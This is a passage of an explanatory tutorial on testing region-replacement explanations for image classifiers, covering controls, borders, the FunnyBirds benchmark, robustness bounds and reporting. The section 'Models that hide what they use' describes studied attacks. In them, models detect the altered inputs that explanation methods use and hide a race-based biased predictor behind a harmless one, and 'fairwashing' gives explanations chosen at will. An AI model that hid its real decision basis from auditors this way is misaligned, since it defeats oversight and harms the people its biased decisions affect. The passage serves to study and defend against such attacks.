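The calculation assumes that the other patients' disease is as severe as this patient's. If it is milder, the control swap also removed some disease, and 0.25 is too low. For example, if equally severe tissue would have scored 0.80 on average instead of 0.75, the true difference is 0.30. If the other patients' disease is more severe, 0.25 is too high.

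The comparison also assumes that healthy and diseased tissue fit equally well. A shrunken hippocampus from another patient may fit this patient's brain better than a healthy one, and the healthy composites would then have worse seams. For the same reason, the two groups of references should match in age, sex and scanner.

Finally, subtracting the drops assumes that the swap adds a fixed amount to the effect of the content. The share of the drop that the control accounts for depends on the scale. It is 38% in probabilities and 48% in log-odds, where the average drop is 2.20 and the control's is 1.06.

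The control can change a conclusion about real classifiers. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, some of the same class and some of a random class. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks on nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect".

| Training images | Original photographs | Same-class background | Random-class background |
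|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Only images from the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

In the middle column, where the new background comes from the right class, the first network loses 13.9 percentage points and the second loses 6.4. The mismatch in class accounts for the rest of their total losses of 19.9 and 20.7 points, which is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. From the total losses alone, the two networks would seem to depend on the background about equally. Xiao and colleagues use this comparison because their composites have rough edges and traces of the original background.

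When a generator produces the replacement, the investigator can also use it to reconstruct the original image without removing anything. In *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images with a diffusion model, reconstruction left a classifier's raw scores almost unchanged. However, the generator reproduced small text poorly, which could matter if a classifier relied on a hospital's printed labels. In *Counterfactual Tests*, removing an object shifted the models' answers more than reconstruction alone did. Reconstructing existing content may be easier than generating new content, so this control can miss artefacts that appear only when the generator fills a gap.

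### Changing the references and the borders

Using several references shows whether one unusual donor image produced the effect. In the invented example, inserting healthy tissue lowered the score by 0.30 to 0.50, and every composite with healthy tissue scored below every composite with diseased tissue.

Ten swaps in each of 20 patients do not give 200 independent results. Wang and Lu calculate confidence intervals by drawing whole source images at random 10,000 times, which keeps all the results from one image together.

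Moving the region's borders shows whether the effect depends on exactly where they were drawn. Enlarging or shrinking the region can reveal evidence just outside it, and replacing a neighbouring region of the same size shows whether any nearby edit would have the same effect. Wang and Lu tested wider, neighbouring and random regions. In their example, only the region containing the cue produced the pattern they were studying, and widening it changed the layer at which the pattern appeared but did not remove it.

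The size of the replaced region can itself help a model identify the missing object. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black backgrounds, then tested it on photographs in which background had replaced the object. It was right about 23% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. They attribute this to the visible size of the box where the object had been, which is a reason to try a region with a different outline.

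In attribution maps, how a program divides the image into regions can matter more than how it calculates their importance. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They graded the maps by symmetric relevance gain, which is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Higher percentages are better, but they can still vary with the replacement.

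| How the map is made | Prediction Difference Analysis | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid, one value per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Square grid, smoothed | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Superpixels, one value per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Superpixels, smoothed | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Within a row, the methods differ by at most 1.3 points. From the top row to the bottom, each method gains between 2.7 and 3.7 points. Smoothing here means giving each pixel a weighted average of the values of nearby regions. Some of its benefit may come from how the test handles ties, because the test removes pixels with equal values in an arbitrary order and unsmoothed maps have many such pixels.

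The choice of method still matters when there are few altered images. With 50 random combinations of hidden regions, Prediction Difference Analysis and RISE scored 16.0, while LIME and SHAP scored 6.8. All these figures come from filling regions with one mean colour, so they may not hold for copied or generated content.

### Trying a second kind of substitute

If replacing a region with copied healthy tissue and with inpainted healthy tissue lowers the score by similar amounts, the effect probably doesn't come from seams or from a generator's texture. Both replacements should represent the same alternative, so comparing healthy tissue with a black square isn't suitable for this check.

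A model sometimes reacts to an image only because the image is incomplete. *DECAF* (You, 2026) separates these reactions from the effect of the content. The method takes two images that differ in one respect, such as the same animal on two backgrounds, and gradually reveals both from the same uninformative starting image. At each stage, it compares the model's scores for the two images. It counts a difference as evidence if it is in the same direction as the difference between the complete images, and as contradiction if it is in the opposite direction. If the complete images receive nearly the same score, it counts any difference along the way as fragility.

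On photographs with exchanged backgrounds, changing only how the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%. The evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. Most of the increase came from pairs that the classifier scored almost alike once they were fully revealed, so someone who looked only at the total might have wrongly concluded that the background mattered much more.

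### Birds with removable parts

Checks like these can rule out particular faults, but they can't reveal the correct answer for an ordinary photograph, because nobody knows it. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) therefore created images of artificial birds whose parts can be removed without leaving a gap. Each of the 50 species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove the beak, a program renders the scene again without it, keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same.

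The training images include birds with missing parts, so these birds are in-distribution for the classifier. A bird without a beak may fit several species, in which case the training labels assign equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts.

The fall in the species' score after the program removes one part serves as that part's true importance. An explanation gets a correctness score of

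correctness = ½ + ½ · (average rank correlation between estimated and true importance)

Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, feet and eyes lowers the score by 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1. If a map ranks the wings above the beak but is otherwise right, the correlation is 0.9 and the correctness is 0.95. Maps unrelated to the true ranking would have an average correctness of 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. All were weak on correctness, because they tended to find the important parts but couldn't reliably rank them. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another.

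The cell-swap method of Goyal and colleagues was also tested. For two birds in the same position that differed in a single part, it made an average of 1.65 mismatched swaps, meaning swaps that did not touch the same part in both images. For birds that differed in about four parts, the average was 2.75. Mismatched swaps therefore occur even when both images clearly show every part.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the "true" importance can miss parts that stand in for each other, like the two dogs, because removing one part at a time treats the parts as if they worked separately. Their completeness tests partly address this by removing either all the parts that an explanation marks as important or all the others, and then checking the prediction.

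Researchers could also use FunnyBirds to test a replacement directly, by inpainting the beak and comparing the classifier's score with its score for the same bird rendered without a beak. If the goal is to measure the effect of removing the beak, any difference between the two scores would be an error caused by the inpainting. But this classifier was trained on birds with missing parts, and a classifier that wasn't might react differently to the same inpainting.

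Later work using the dataset shows that the grading also involves choices. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) explains that, for networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples, the standard test draws a box around each match and fills the whole box with one value, so a neighbouring part inside the box can receive undeserved credit. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) widens the outline of each part slightly to include its edges, and tries thresholds from 1% to 50% of the total attribution for calling a part important.

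*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds don't predict the shape, so any importance a map assigns to them counts as an error. This tests well whether a map finds small objects, but a classifier might recognise a square from one corner, and a map that correctly highlighted only that corner would score lower.

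### Models that hide what they use

All of this assumes that a classifier treats a composite as it treats a real image. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that deliberately do not:

output = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is a biased model, ψ is a harmless one, and a separate detector determines which one is used. Explanation methods mostly query the combined model with altered inputs, so their explanations mostly describe ψ.

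In one test, f predicted whether criminal defendants were high-risk from their race alone, and ψ used a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every test record, and for 84% of them SHAP no longer ranked race first. The model built to fool LIME matched f's predictions on all unaltered records, and the one built to fool SHAP matched them on 91%. The attack was highly effective against LIME once the detector's F1 score passed 0.8, while SHAP's explanations changed more gradually as detection improved.

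The tests used tables, but in images a seam or a black square could make composites easy to detect. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier relies on the border of real images but switches to the lungs whenever it detects a composite. Replacing the border would then have no effect. A same-class control wouldn't expose the problem, because its composites would also trigger the switch. An investigator can estimate the risk by training a separate network to distinguish composites from real images. If that network succeeds easily, the classifier could be detecting composites too.

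A misleading explanation doesn't require anyone to cheat, because ordinary training does little to control how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any classifier there is another that gives identical outputs on all real data but has almost any explanation someone chooses. The proof assumes that real data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. It covers methods that use gradients or pass the score backwards through the network, but not region replacement.

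One of their examples shows why replacement can run into the same trouble. A bank scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. It then adds their taxes, which are always 40% of income, and changes the formula to

0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income + 1000 · (0.4 · income − taxes)

The last term is zero for every real applicant, so no score changes. But the gradient is now 400.1 for income, −1000 for taxes and still 0.9 for gender, which makes gender look trivial. Replacing income but not taxes would produce a similarly large effect, while replacing both consistently would restore the original small effect.

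### What each kind of removal guarantees

In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) calculate how much an explanation can change when the image or the model changes. The table gives their upper limits on the change in a score computed with part of the image removed.

| Removal | After a change to the image | Between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline or marginal | L · distance | Largest difference between the models on any possible input |
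| Conditional | (L + 2BM) · distance | Largest difference between the models on real data |

L limits how quickly the model's score can change with its input, and B is the largest size a score can have. M limits how quickly the distribution of plausible contents can change with the surroundings. The distance is measured between the parts of the two images that stay visible.

Conditional removal has a weaker guarantee of a stable explanation than baseline or marginal removal when the image changes, because a small change in the surroundings may also change what is likely to fill the gap. Its guarantee is stronger when the model changes, because it must give two models the same explanation if they agree on all real data, while the other two methods may not. This explains the success of Slack and colleagues' attack and the earlier results on the census network.

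Real inpainters only approximate the conditional distribution, and a more general result shows what this can cost. If two models differ by at most δ on a certain set of inputs, and a share Q of the composites belongs to that set, then

difference between the models' average scores ≤ δ · Q + 2B · (1 − Q)

With B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.01 if every composite falls inside the set. If one composite in ten falls outside it, the limit rises to 0.009 + 0.2 = 0.209. A composite made with class-conditional tissue can fall outside the set even when the tissue looks perfect, as with the healthy left hippocampus beside a shrunken right one.

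These are worst-case limits, and Lin and colleagues describe them as conservative. A higher limit doesn't mean explanations will vary more in practice, and a stable explanation isn't necessarily right.

### What to report

For every altered image, Wang and Lu record the source image, the original prediction, the area of the mask, the reference image, the amount of unintended change, the result of the quality check and the effect on the score. A full report of a region-replacement explanation should state:

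- the model and version, the class, and whether scores are probabilities or log-odds
- the question, the direction of the test (removal or insertion) and the reason for choosing the substitute, preferably written down before anyone saw the results
- where the substitutes came from, including how the references were matched or which generator, training data, prompts and random seeds produced them
- how the region was outlined, its size, and any registration, widening or smoothing
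- the number of images and substitutes, and how many the investigator excluded and why
- the original score, the average and spread after replacement, and the same figures for the control
- the results with other borders and a second substitute, including those that disagree

In the invented scan, replacing the left hippocampus with tissue from five healthy people of similar age, scanned on the same machine, lowered the disease score from 0.90 to an average of 0.50 (range 0.40 to 0.60). Using tissue from five patients with similarly severe disease lowered it to 0.75 (range 0.65 to 0.85).
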